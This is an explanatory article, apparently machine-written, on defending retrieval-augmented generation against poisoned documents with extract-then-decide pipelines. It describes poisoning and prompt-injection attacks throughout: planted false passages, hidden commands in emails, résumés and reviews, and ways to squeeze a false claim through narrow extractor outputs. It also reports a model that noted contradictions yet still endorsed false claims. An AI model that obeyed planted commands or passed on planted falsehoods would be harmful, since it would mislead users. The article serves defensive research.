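# Extract-then-decide pipelines as a defence against poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation

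## Poisoned documents and the two-step pipeline

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection of documents, then gives them to a language model along with the question so that it can write an answer. Web search tools that write out answers work this way, as do many company assistants that draw on internal files. RAG lets a model use information that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also gives anyone who can get a document into the collection some influence over the answer. A poisoned document is one that an attacker has planted or altered so that a system retrieving it gives the answer the attacker wants.

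One defence, the extract-then-decide pipeline, splits the work between two components. An extractor, which is a language model, reads the raw passages and writes down structured facts. A decider, which can be another model or ordinary program code, produces the answer from those facts and never receives the passages.

### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave RAG its name. Its document store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words.

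The process starts when a user asks a question. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the question. A second encoder has already converted every passage in the store. The system then scores each passage T against the question Q:

score(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the two encoders, and sim is a measure of how close two lists of numbers lie, usually their dot product or cosine. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, and joins them to the question. The model writes its answer from the result. (In the 2020 design the model read each passage separately alongside the question and the system combined the resulting probabilities. Nowadays all k passages usually go into a single prompt.)

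That prompt can be very simple. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses one that tells the model to answer briefly from the supplied passages and to say so when they don't contain the answer.

Nothing in this sequence tests whether a passage is true. The score measures closeness of meaning, and a false statement about pump warranties is as close to a question about pump warranties as a true one. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter against poisoning, describes RAG as trusting retrieved evidence by default. Lewis and colleagues counted it as a strength that an operator could update the system's knowledge by replacing the document store, without retraining anything, but an attacker who plants a document uses the same feature.

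### What the attacker can and cannot do

An attacker can plant a document without breaking into any system. They can edit a page on a shared wiki, or publish a website or fake news story and wait for the system to collect it. Inside a company, an employee can add a text to the private knowledge base. Zou and colleagues list all of these routes and cite a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds files and an assistant's saved memory as routes, and notes that poison placed there persists across queries and sessions.

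Researchers usually grant the attacker little else. In Zou and colleagues' set-up, the attacker chooses some questions and a false answer to each, and can add a few texts per question, but cannot read the rest of the store or inspect or query the model. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also rules out changing or deleting the honest documents and interfering with the user's question. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which presents an extract-then-decide pipeline, also denies the attacker access to the system prompt and the internal state of every step, though its attacker knows the type of retriever and family of model the system uses.

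Two of these assumptions have only a limited effect on the attack's success. Zou and colleagues ran the attack with and without access to the retriever's parameters, and on one of their question sets it succeeded 97% of the time either way. The attacker also does not need to guess the user's exact wording. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, success on the same set fell only to 87%.

All three teams worked with public datasets, to which they could add any text they liked. Their results therefore don't show how hard it is to get a text into a particular live system, a question Lu and colleagues explicitly leave outside their study.

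### PoisonedRAG

The targeted version of the attack dates from February 2024, when Zou and colleagues released *PoisonedRAG*. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public question sets, had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question in stores holding millions. Each planted text had to rank among the top passages and, once retrieved, lead the model to the wrong answer. The headline success rate was 90%. It was 97% with PaLM 2, then a large Google model, on the Natural Questions set, whose store held about 2.7 million texts.

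The attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions, depending on the question set, even with a larger store, a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages. The model reads only the top few passages, so the millions ranked below them don't affect its answer. In the version of the attack without access to the retriever, only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions brought up any planted text and none got a different answer because of it, so an operator making spot checks would probably notice nothing.

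The 97% figure comes from a test in which the model had almost nothing but poisoned text to read. The system fetched five passages, and nearly all of the five that the attacker had planted were among them. When the researchers fetched 50 passages instead, so that poison made up about a tenth of the text, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, dropped from 99% to 41%.

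That is still a lot of wrong answers. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the poisoned texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. Both findings can be true if most of the 45 honest passages were on topic but didn't contain the correct answer, which seems likely.

Later attackers have tried planting fewer texts. Lu and colleagues plant one per question and report success rates from 61% to 91% across three question sets and four models. However, the models were small (four to eight billion parameters), and so were the stores. For Natural Questions, the store held 115 to 127 honest passages for 100 questions, or about one for each planted text. The lowest success rates, 61% to 63%, came from the largest store, which held 9,139 passages. Competition from honest text may explain the difference,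 although the question sets also differ in other ways.

### Injected instructions and false content

An attacker can plant a document that contains an injected instruction, which is text meant to command the model reading it, or a false-content attack, which only states something false or misleading.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference between commands and false claims with an assistant looking for a cheap flight. The assistant finds a website selling tickets for £100. In one version of the page, the owner tells the assistant to disregard competitors even if they charge less. In the other, the owner falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. Either page may win the sale, but only the first contains a command. An honest owner could make the same refund promise in the same words, and buying there would then be the right decision. The assistant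 therefore cannot tell from the page alone whether the promise is true.

Injected instructions work because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the retrieved text as one stream of words. Developers can mark the boundary between them, but Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that they cannot separate the two unambiguously. Injected commands tend to be conspicuous, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detected them with few errors. False content gives a detector much less evidence. As *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out, attackers design poisoned documents to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that judges the text alone relies on material the attacker controls.

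Zou and colleagues tried both kinds on the same system, with five planted texts per question each time.

| Question set | Injected instructions succeeded | False content succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 93% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 71% | 91% |

Much of the gap probably comes from retrieval. On Natural Questions, the texts with commands filled 73% of the top five places, compared with 96% for the false statements. On HotpotQA, both kinds filled nearly every place, and their success rates were almost equal. These figures are for PaLM 2, and newer models may well respond differently to commands.

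### The pump warranty, in one prompt and in two steps

Suppose a customer asks an assistant how long the warranty on a pump lasts. The search returns three passages. Two are honest and give 2 years. An attacker wrote the remaining one, and it gives 10. An ordinary RAG system would assemble a prompt like this:

```
Answer the question from the passages below. Be brief.
If the passages do not contain the answer, reply that you do not know.

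Passage 1 (manufacturer's manual): The pump carries a warranty of
2 years from the date of purchase.
Passage 2 (dealer's product page): Warranty: 2 years.
Passage 3 (page on a public website): Under the manufacturer's
current terms, every pump has a 10-year warranty.

Question: How long does the warranty on the pump last?
```

The model that reads this also writes the answer. It may follow the two passages that agree, or it may prefer Passage 3, which sounds more recent. Any style, emphasis or claimed authority that the attacker adds to the passage reaches the model unaltered.

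In an extract-then-decide pipeline, the extractor reads the same three passages and turns each into a fact record: one assertion, made up of an entity, a relation and a value, with a pointer to its source. The decider receives the question and this:

| Entity | Relation | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| pump | warranty period | 2 years | Passage 1, manufacturer's manual |
| pump | warranty period | 2 years | Passage 2, dealer's product page |
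| pump | warranty period | 10 years | Passage 3, public website |

The mention of "current terms" is gone, along with the hint that the other passages are out of date, but the false figure remains. A faithful extractor will copy the figure, because Passage 3 does contain a claim about the warranty.

In a different attack, passage 3 orders any model that reads it to answer "10 years" and no longer makes any claim about the pump. The ordinary system puts that order in the same prompt as the developer's instructions, and the model may follow it. The split system's table records warranty periods and has no column for orders. If the extractor ignores the order, the table has two rows, both with the value 2 years, and the attack never reaches the decider. If the extractor follows it, the table also contains a row with the value 10 years, which the decider cannot distinguish from a genuine one.

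So the split on its own is aimed at commands. To deal with false statements, the pipeline also needs a rule for handling a table that contains 2, 2 and 10. The decider could go with the majority, which works here but would fail if the attacker had planted three pages instead of one. It could rank the manufacturer above an unknown website, which requires reliable provenance (a record of who published each document, where and when). It could also decline to answer.

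### Measuring success without rewarding silence

Because a system can answer "I can't tell", one number isn't enough to describe a defence. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system endorses the attacker's claim. For the pump, "10 years" counts as a success for the attacker, while "2 years" and "I can't tell" both count as failures. A system that answers "I can't tell" to every question is useless, but its attack success rate is zero, the best possible score.

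Two further measures show this. The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers instead of declining, and researchers normally measure it without poisoned documents. Correctness on answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that get a right answer. Out of 100 questions, a system that answers half and is right on 90% of those gives 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while a system that answers all of them and is right on 60% gives 60 right and 40 wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The system that always declines has an answer rate of zero, and its correctness is undefined because it gives no answers to grade.

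Yu and colleagues report that an early version of their pipeline rejected nearly every claim it extracted and answered only 4% to 14% of clean questions, depending on the dataset. Changes to the prompts later raised the average to 60%.

Attack success rates from different studies are also hard to compare, so a defence should be judged against an undefended system in the same experiment. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, so "2 years, not 10 years" would count as one. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, this automatic count gave 97% and human judgement gave 92%. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. Their undefended system averaged 27.5% over five datasets, far below the 90% in *PoisonedRAG*, but the attacks also differed. Yu and colleagues' standard attack placed one planted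 document among ten passages, while Zou and colleagues planted five for a system that read five.

There are three main positions on how to defend such a system. Yu and colleagues would keep untrusted text away from any model that writes the final answer. Schlichtkrull would have the system look for outside evidence and check how reliable the source is before relying on what it has retrieved. Others would give the full passages to a strong reasoning model, which they think can detect fraud that would be hidden if the passages were reduced to rows in a table.

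## The case for keeping the deciding model away from the documents

The idea behind Yu and colleagues' position comes from work on assistants that act for their users, for instance by sending email or buying goods. If such an assistant obeys a command hidden in a message, an attacker could empty the user's inbox. Engineers working on this problem assume that, for any model, someone will eventually write a text that fools it. Detectors and special training make that harder, but attackers adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

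Some engineers assume that an attacker completely controls the model that reads the documents, so they limit what that model can do. If a fully hijacked reader can do little harm, the defence also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, whichever model does the reading, and no detector offers that. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to a 2003 technique for operating systems, in which a small trusted process holds the dangerous powers and untrusted helpers can reach them only through a narrow interface.

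### Willison's two models

Willison (2023) applied this to language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In his design, a privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email.

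1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name `VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches it. The privileged model learns that `VAR1` exists, but not what it contains.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`, and the controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as `VAR2` and reports that it is ready.
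5. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `VAR2`. The controller swaps in the text as it displays the reply to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads the order, and that model can't delete anything. But its output can still contain the order, so Willison forbids developers from passing that output to the privileged model unless the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Ordinary code can then check that the output is one of those categories before passing it on.

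Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the system worse to use, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model wastes the effort.

The pattern is also a poor fit for answering questions from documents. In the pump example, the privileged model would display `VAR2` without seeing any passage's warranty information. If the quarantined model had taken its answer from the planted page, the user would read "10 years". The pattern protects the privileged model, but the answer reaches the user unchecked. A system meant to compare the values 2, 2 and 10 has to pass some of the documents' content to the privileged model.

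### One reader per document

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, one of which is Willison's pattern. In all six, once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering an action with consequences. In the paper's example of Willison's pattern, a quarantined model finds an email address in a text, and the privileged model passes it to the email function as a variable without seeing it. The quarantined model may also return a result that the privileged model can read, if that result satisfies strict constraints.

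The map-reduce pattern, which they treat as a special case of Willison's, is closer to an extract-then-decide pipeline. In the map step, a separate, isolated model processes each document and returns a small result. In the reduce step, another component combines the results. That component can be ordinary code, using an operation that is robust to a few corrupted results, or a model with tools, provided that software has first checked every result, for example with a filter that accepts only a number.

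Their example is an assistant that has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. In a naive version, one model reads all the files, and a malicious file can order it to collect other documents and send them to the attacker. In the map-reduce version, one isolated model per file answers yes or no to whether the file contains an invoice, and another model emails the files marked yes. A malicious file can now do no more than get itself marked as an invoice. (This holds only if the model that writes the email attaches the files without reading them, a point the example leaves open.)

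Similarly, if one model in a product recommender reads all the customer reviews together, an instruction in a review of one toaster can make it recommend a different toaster. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose having an isolated model reduce each review to fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and then aggregating these for each product. A dishonest review can still receive every favourable category, but only for the product it covers. For résumé screening, an isolated model turns each résumé into fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree, or into a score. Candidates can still inflate their own entries, but can no longer make the system mark down everyone who worked for a rival company.

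Beurer-Kellner and colleagues defend all three designs by comparing the injection with ordinary dishonesty. A hijacked reader can mark a file as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by sending a real invoice. Similarly, a job candidate who hides a command in a résumé does no better than one who submits an unusually good résumé. This comparison is reassuring for someone worried about hijacking, but less so in RAG, where a plausible false document is already a successful attack.

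Using a separate extractor for each passage limits the damage a poisoned passage can do. If a single extractor reads all three pump passages in one prompt, a command planted in passage 3 could make it write "10 years" in the manufacturer's row as well. With one extractor per passage, passage 3 can corrupt only its own row, and the rows from the two unpoisoned passages reach the decider intact.

### How much may cross from reader to decider

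The guarantee depends on what the reader is allowed to return. One way to compare the options is to count the different messages that an attacker could send after taking full control of the reader, for example through passage 3, the planted page with the 10-year warranty.

The narrowest useful output is yes or no. Suppose each reader reports whether its passage gives a warranty of more than two years. An attacker who poisons passage 3 can make its reader answer yes, but this gives the decider only one false vote and no false warranty length. The readers of unpoisoned passages are also limited to yes or no, and the developer has to know the right question before any model reads the passages.

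With a fixed category, the developer might offer "up to 1 year", "2 years", "3 to 5 years", "more than 5 years" and "not stated". The attacker can choose any of the five. The user may come to believe the warranty is long, but the attacker can't say how long or add a reason to believe it.

A number limited to a range, such as a whole number of years from 0 to 30, allows 31 messages. If the attacker's false claim is 10 years, the entire claim fits into the number, and a range check that would reject 200 would accept it. The effect on the answer depends on how the decider combines the rows. The median of 2, 2 and 10 is 2, whereas the mean is about 4.7. Like a majority vote, the median fails once the attacker plants three pages.

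Software can stop a hijacked reader from inventing quotations by checking that the quoted words appear in the document. But the attacker wrote the words in a poisoned document, so passage 3 can contain a remark about "current terms", or a command to the decider, for the reader to copy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest verbatim quotation for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by displaying extracts from the official leaflet. They assume the leaflet is trustworthy and treat the user as the possible attacker, though such a user could still get the model to leave out a warning. A length limit helps against commands. For a coding assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest capping function names at 30 characters, which leaves little room for a command, but a limit of that length would still allow a planted claim such as "10-year warranty", which has 16.

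An attacker can do the most when the reader is allowed to pass the decider a free-form sentence. A hijacked reader can state the false figure, argue that the manual is out of date and add an instruction to the decider, even if no document contains those words. Willison warned about this kind of chaining. Such a system may still resist many attacks in practice, since they may fail to hijack the reader, but there is no longer a guarantee.

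The extracted output therefore has to be about as long as a quotation to carry a command, but a single number is enough to carry the false warranty. A developer who shortens the output to block commands will usually still leave room for a false answer, because the correct answer needs the same space.

Several narrow outputs can also together carry as much information as a wide one. Five yes/no answers can encode 32 different values, and a long enough list of permitted values can spell out a text. Jacob and colleagues limit lists to a small length for this reason. A whole number with no upper limit has the same weakness in principle, because any text can be encoded as a large number. The decider would have to decode it, though.

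A fact record is narrow if, for example, its value field accepts only a number of years. The records in Yu and colleagues' pipeline are wider. They hold an entity, a relation and an object as text with no fixed vocabulary, and the extractor is prompted to keep the document's own wording where possible. Such a field can hold a short sentence, so the strict guarantee doesn't cover it.

### What the restriction costs

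Jacob and colleagues built three assistants in which the quarantined model may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may not return free text.

In the shopping assistant, the quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The deciding model receives the median of each score. The calendar assistant's quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of time slots. The bug-fixing assistant's quarantined model reduces a bug report to categories, file numbers and line numbers. A planner without access to the report then drafts three repair plans, and a model that has read the report returns only the number of the best plan.

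The researchers attacked each assistant with a planted command to abandon the product, reveal private calendar entries or create an unwanted file. They measured task completion separately, without attacks.

| Assistant | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
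| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zero attack success rates follow from the design, and the researchers ran the attacks only to confirm them, so the task completion rates are more informative. Scheduling lost nothing, because a list of time slots contains nearly everything the decider needs. Bug fixing lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural-language detail in real bug reports. Finding a workable format for those reports also took considerable trial and error. A question about the length of a warranty is probably closer to the scheduling task, while a question about why a manufacturer recalled a pump would be closer to bug fixing.

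Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent deception. An attacker can still get the quarantined model to return permitted values that mislead the deciding model. The shopping assistant is also vulnerable in another way, because its deciding model still reads the rest of the product page in full. The researchers treated only the reviews as untrusted, so the dishonest ticket seller in Schlichtkrull's example could have put his refund promise outside the reviews, where the deciding model would read it directly.

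### CaMeL, FIDES and a machine-checked analysis

Storing data in variables that the privileged model never reads does not make the data safe to use. The model can send an email to the address in `VAR1` without seeing it, but if an attacker chose that address, the email goes to the attacker. Google DeepMind described a system in 2025, CaMeL, that restricts where data may go. As Willison explains, CaMeL converts the user's request into a program in a Python-like language, then checks the inputs and outputs of each step to enforce those restrictions. He welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in his own pattern.

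This protection assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that someone has set suitable rules for the data. It doesn't extend to the content of the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a program that reads today's calendar, has a model format it and emails the result to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can't add a step to the program or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email.

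FIDES, also from 2025, labels content by trust and confidentiality and checks the labels on every tool call against a policy, according to Dongol. Its developers also suggested in a side note that true/false values and fixed choices could safely be passed back to the planning model but, according to Jacob and colleagues, didn't develop or test the idea. A low-trust label would fit the planted pump page, but it would fit an honest page on the same website equally well.

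Dongol's analysis gives the most precise account of what separation can guarantee. He wrote the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and they run to about 31,600 lines. The analysis concerns leaks of the user's private data. A rule that nothing an outsider receives may depend on private data would be too strict, because a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to reveal when its user is free. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same controls but has a model that never obeys outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, for any two possible values of the private data, s₁ and s₂,

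leak_real(s₁, s₂) ⟹ leak_reference(s₁, s₂)

Here leak(s₁, s₂) means that some attacker input makes the agent behave visibly differently depending on whether the data is s₁ or s₂. An injection therefore counts as harmful only if it reveals a difference that no input could have revealed through the normal task.

His main positive result, the fence theorem, concerns an agent that permanently loses certain tools when it first reads untrusted content. If those include every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. If the agent instead keeps its sending tool until after it has read an attacker's email and then a secret, an injected command can send the secret before the tool is removed.

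The theorem holds only if each injection amounts to a single tool call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't decide when to obey by looking at a secret. It assumes the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The surrounding software must meet seven assumptions, including that every tool call and every untrusted read passes through a trusted monitor. Dongol also points out that a monitor that blocks everything trivially satisfies the definition, so developers have to check separately that the agent still does its job. If the normal task lets an outsider test one guess at a secret code, an injection that reveals the whole code still counts as relatively secure under the definition, because for any two codes some guess would have distinguished them.

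For dual-LLM agents, Dongol assumes the attacker can choose how the quarantined model answers each query, using anything the query contained. An injection can then only corrupt an answer. In the pump example, that answer is the figure 10. It reveals no private data, so it isn't a leak, and Dongol's analysis excludes attacks that mislead an agent without leaking anything.

### The Cordon Principle

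Willison's design keeps untrusted text away from the model that can call tools. Yu and colleagues apply the same separation to the model that writes the answer. Their Cordon Principle states: "No agent capable of final natural-language synthesis may access untrusted natural-language evidence." The final model works from extracted claims that have passed an audit. In their main test, the full pipeline reduced the attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%.

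Giving one model the documents and warning it about contradictions might need less compute. Yu and colleagues tested this approach on 100 questions, half from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and half from Natural Questions. All the systems used DeepSeek-Chat.

One alternative was a contradiction prompt. It told the model to compare the documents, ignore anything that conflicted with other sources or established facts, and lean towards "I don't know" when it found a contradiction. The other was a danger check in two calls. The first labelled the retrieved set as dangerous or safe. The second answered from the documents if the label was "safe" and from the model's own knowledge if it was "dangerous".

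| System | SciFact | Natural Questions | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 54% | 14% | 34% |
| Contradiction prompt | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Danger check | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Yu and colleagues' pipeline | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues report that the model with the contradiction prompt noted contradictions in its written reasoning and still endorsed the false claim on 24% of the questions. They call this the monitoring-control gap, meaning that a model can detect suspect evidence without the detection determining its answer. If they are right, better detection inside the same model won't be enough, because nothing forces the model to act on what it detects.

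The danger check did better than the contradiction prompt, which offers some further support. When its first call reports danger, only a single label is supposed to influence the answer, so on those questions it works much like a reader with a yes/no output.

With 100 questions, however, a fall from 34% to 24% could be due to chance, although the difference between 24% and zero could not. The undefended rate on SciFact is 54% here, but 62% and 43% in other comparisons of the same model in the same paper. The model with the contradiction prompt also said "I don't know" on 82% of the attacked questions. Refusals are supposed to count as rejecting the claim, so 82% and 24% shouldn't add up to more than 100%, and Yu and colleagues don't explain why they do. Perhaps some answers said "I don't know" but also repeated the false claim.

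The experiment also tested only one chat model, whose technical report dates from 2024. That model remained open to a substantial share of attacks even with a warning in the prompt. A model trained to reason at length might behave differently, so the gap may not be permanent.

### Reading without being influenced

Yu and colleagues also offer a reason to expect that no prompt could close the gap completely. Current language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). At each position t, a step called attention mixes in information from the tokens up to that point:

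h(t) = Σⱼ α(t, j) · v(j)

Here v(j) is a list of numbers representing token j, and α(t, j) is its weight at position t. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so h(t) is a weighted average. To ignore a poisoned passage entirely, the model would need to give every token in the passage a weight of exactly zero at every position where it writes the answer.

Yu and colleagues argue that a prompt can't ensure a model ignores a poisoned passage. To judge whether a token is suspicious, the model has to compute attention involving that token, which mixes some of the token's content into the internal state that later layers build on. An instruction to distrust the passage may reduce the attention weights on its tokens but isn't guaranteed to remove them, whereas a final model that never receives the passage can't attend to it.

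Yu and colleagues present this as an informal interpretation, not a fully formal theorem. They consider a proof intractable because it would have to rule out every possible instruction and every pattern of attention that might bring the weights to zero. They regard the experiment as their evidence and the argument as a possible explanation for the result.

The first part of the argument is sound. Softmax, the standard formula for attention weights, always gives a number above zero, so the poisoned text does leave some trace. However, that trace needn't change the answer. If "2 years" is far more probable than "10 years", it will still be more probable after a small shift in the model's internal state. The text's influence can also work against the attacker, for example by leading the model to flag passage 3 as implausible. The argument therefore supports only the narrow claim that a prompt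 can't provide the kind of guarantee that removing the text provides. It doesn't establish how often a model that reads the text will be fooled. It also applies to the extractor, which is a transformer and reads every word of the planted page, so the attacker may still influence the answer through the extractor's records.

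## A full pipeline step by step: extraction, audit, gate and answer

The most complete published pipeline of this kind is Cordon-MAS, which Yu and colleagues released as a preprint in May 2026. Its extractor does the same job as the one in the pump example, but three components share the decider's work. An Auditor scores the fact records, a Gate decides whether enough of them remain to answer the question, and a Synthesizer writes the answer. Each component is a language model with its own prompt.

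```
records   = Extractor(question, passages)
for each record:
    risk  = influence × (1 − support)
certified = the records with a risk of 0.45 or less
verdict   = Gate(question, certified)
if verdict is ANSWERABLE:
    answer = Synthesizer(question, certified)
else:
    decline to answer
```

### What each component reads

| Component | Receives | Never receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Question and raw passages | (no restriction) | Fact records |
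| Auditor | Fact records | Passages | A risk rating for each record |
| Gate | Question and certified records | Passages, rejected records | ANSWERABLE, INSUFFICIENT or CONFLICTING |
| Synthesizer | Question and certified records | Passages, rejected records | An answer that cites records |

The Extractor is prompted to list the factual assertions that bear on the question without judging whether they are true. In Yu and colleagues' example, it turns the sentence "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" into a record with the entity "Coltsfoot", the relation "supports" and the object "sleep". As in the pump example, the record keeps the claim but drops the framing, in this case "Research demonstrates".

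Yu and colleagues originally instructed the Synthesizer to re-examine the certified records before answering. The system declined too many clean questions, so they instructed the Synthesizer to trust the Gate's decision instead. As a result, no later step is designed to catch a false record that gets past the Gate.

The published prompt gives the Extractor all the retrieved passages at once and asks it to fill in the source of each record, although Yu and colleagues elsewhere describe extraction as treating each document independently. Because the passages share a prompt, a command planted in one could make the Extractor list a false claim under several sources, creating the support the Auditor looks for. Running the Extractor once per passage would protect against this by letting ordinary code fill in the source.

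Yu and colleagues give three different lists of the fields in a record. Their main description has an entity, a relation, an object, a source document and the passage's rank in the search results. The prompt leaves out the rank and adds an identifier and a confidence score, so the planted pump page might produce this:

```
claim_id:   doc_3_claim_1
entity:     pump
relation:   has warranty period
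object:     10 years
source_doc: doc_3
confidence: 0.95
```

The confidence score measures the Extractor's certainty that the passage contains the claim, so a clearly written false claim should score highly. The remaining list replaces the entity, relation and object with a single field for the claim's text, and adds a risk score. Software can compare two records in the form shown above field by field, but free text is harder to compare.

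### Checking the three invariants in a log

Yu and colleagues state three invariants, or conditions that must hold on every run:

- **Dirty-read isolation:** the Synthesizer never receives raw document text.
- **Claim-only communication:** the components send each other structured records, never free-form prose.
- **Certified synthesis:** a record reaches the Synthesizer only after extraction, a passing risk score and a Gate verdict of ANSWERABLE.

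They say that anyone can test these by inspecting how the system's state changes, but they don't describe the tests. An operator who logs every prompt and message could check isolation by rebuilding the Synthesizer's prompt from the fixed template, the question and the certified records, then confirming that it matches the logged prompt exactly. Searching the prompt for sentences from the documents would raise false alarms, because the Extractor copies the documents' wording where it can.

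The operator could check claim-only communication by running a schema validator on each message. This program checks fields and their types, and would report any extra field or overlong value. To check certified synthesis, the operator would take each record identifier in the Synthesizer's prompt and look earlier in the log for the matching extraction, risk score and Gate verdict.

A run can pass all these checks and still give the customer the false answer "10 years". The invariants only restrict how a claim reaches the Synthesizer, so they allow a false record through if the Auditor certified it.

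### The audit score

The Auditor's formula is meant to catch claims that have a large effect on the answer but little backing from other documents:

risk(c) = influence(c) × (1 − support(c))

The support for a record c is the share of records about the same entity, from other documents, that agree with c. The influence of c is how much the answer changes when the system removes c. The system measures that change using the cosine similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encoders produce from text.

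The Auditor rejects a record if its risk is above 0.65, certifies it if the risk is 0.45 or less, and marks it as uncertain if the risk is in between. Only certified records reach the Synthesizer. Fewer than 5% of records were uncertain in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues justify the thresholds by what the formula means and have not tested others.

Assume that each of the three pump records has an influence of 0.8.

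| Record | Agreeing records from other documents | Support | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (manual) | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Certify |
| 2 years (dealer) | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Certify |
| 10 years (public website) | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.8 | Reject |

The Gate receives two matching records and returns ANSWERABLE, and the Synthesizer answers "2 years".

Now suppose the manufacturer extended the warranty to 10 years last week, and only the public website has been updated. Every number in the table stays the same. The Auditor assigns the true record a risk of 0.8 and rejects it, and the customer gets the outdated answer. The formula has no term for who published a claim or when, so it can't distinguish an honest correction from a planted claim.

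If only one retrieved passage mentions the pump, support is zero divided by zero, and Yu and colleagues don't say what value to use. Setting it to zero again gives a risk of 0.8. Their Auditor prompt is more lenient, since it describes lone claims as suspicious when they contradict a consensus.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) distinguishes contradicted figures from unconfirmed ones. The system extracts figures from tax and benefits documents with fixed text patterns and compares them in a registry of claims. It labels a figure "suspicious" if it contradicts the available evidence and "unverified" if the registry has nothing comparable. Under these rules, the 10-year record would be suspicious if two other documents gave 2 years, and unverified if no other document gave a figure. An attacker who plants the only document on a subject would also get "unverified", but the operator would at least know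 that nobody had confirmed the claim.

In Cordon-MAS, a lone record that passes the Auditor may still fail at the Gate. The published prompt tells the Gate to return INSUFFICIENT whenever the only supporting evidence comes from one document. But Yu and colleagues report that they relaxed this rule when revising the prompts, so that a lone record fails only if its confidence score is low. It isn't clear which version produced the results.

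The single-source problem also affects questions that need facts from several documents. To find out where the pump's designer was born, a system might need one page for the designer's name and another for the birthplace, and each fact may appear only once. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their Auditor and Gate can't detect chains of inference that cross documents. The pipeline's lowest answer rate, 40%, was on HotpotQA, which is built from such questions.

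### When two records agree

Yu and colleagues publish an algorithm for deciding whether two records agree. The records must come from different documents and name the same entity, after the software removes minor words and expands abbreviations. Their relations must match or belong to the same one of five groups of synonyms, such as "causes" and "triggers". Finally, the Jaccard similarity of their objects must be above 0.5. This is the number of distinct words the two objects share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

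That last test correctly finds that "2 years" and "10 years" disagree, since they share one word out of three, a similarity of 0.33. It works badly when the Extractor keeps the original wording, as instructed. The manual's "2 years from the date of purchase" shares only two of seven words with the dealer's "2 years", so the two correct records no longer agree. If the planted page gives "10 years from the date of purchase", it shares six of eight words with the manual's record, a similarity of 0.75, so those two do agree. With influence still at 0.8, the Auditor would now certify the false record and the manual's record, both at a risk of 0.4, and reject the dealer's at 0.8.

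Support also falls when a document contains more than one relevant claim about an entity. In the earlier example with short values, the dealer's page might also yield a record that the warranty covers parts and labour. This record doesn't contradict the manual's, but the manual's record would now be compared with three others and agree with only one. Its support would drop to one third, its risk would rise to 0.53, and the Auditor would mark it as uncertain.

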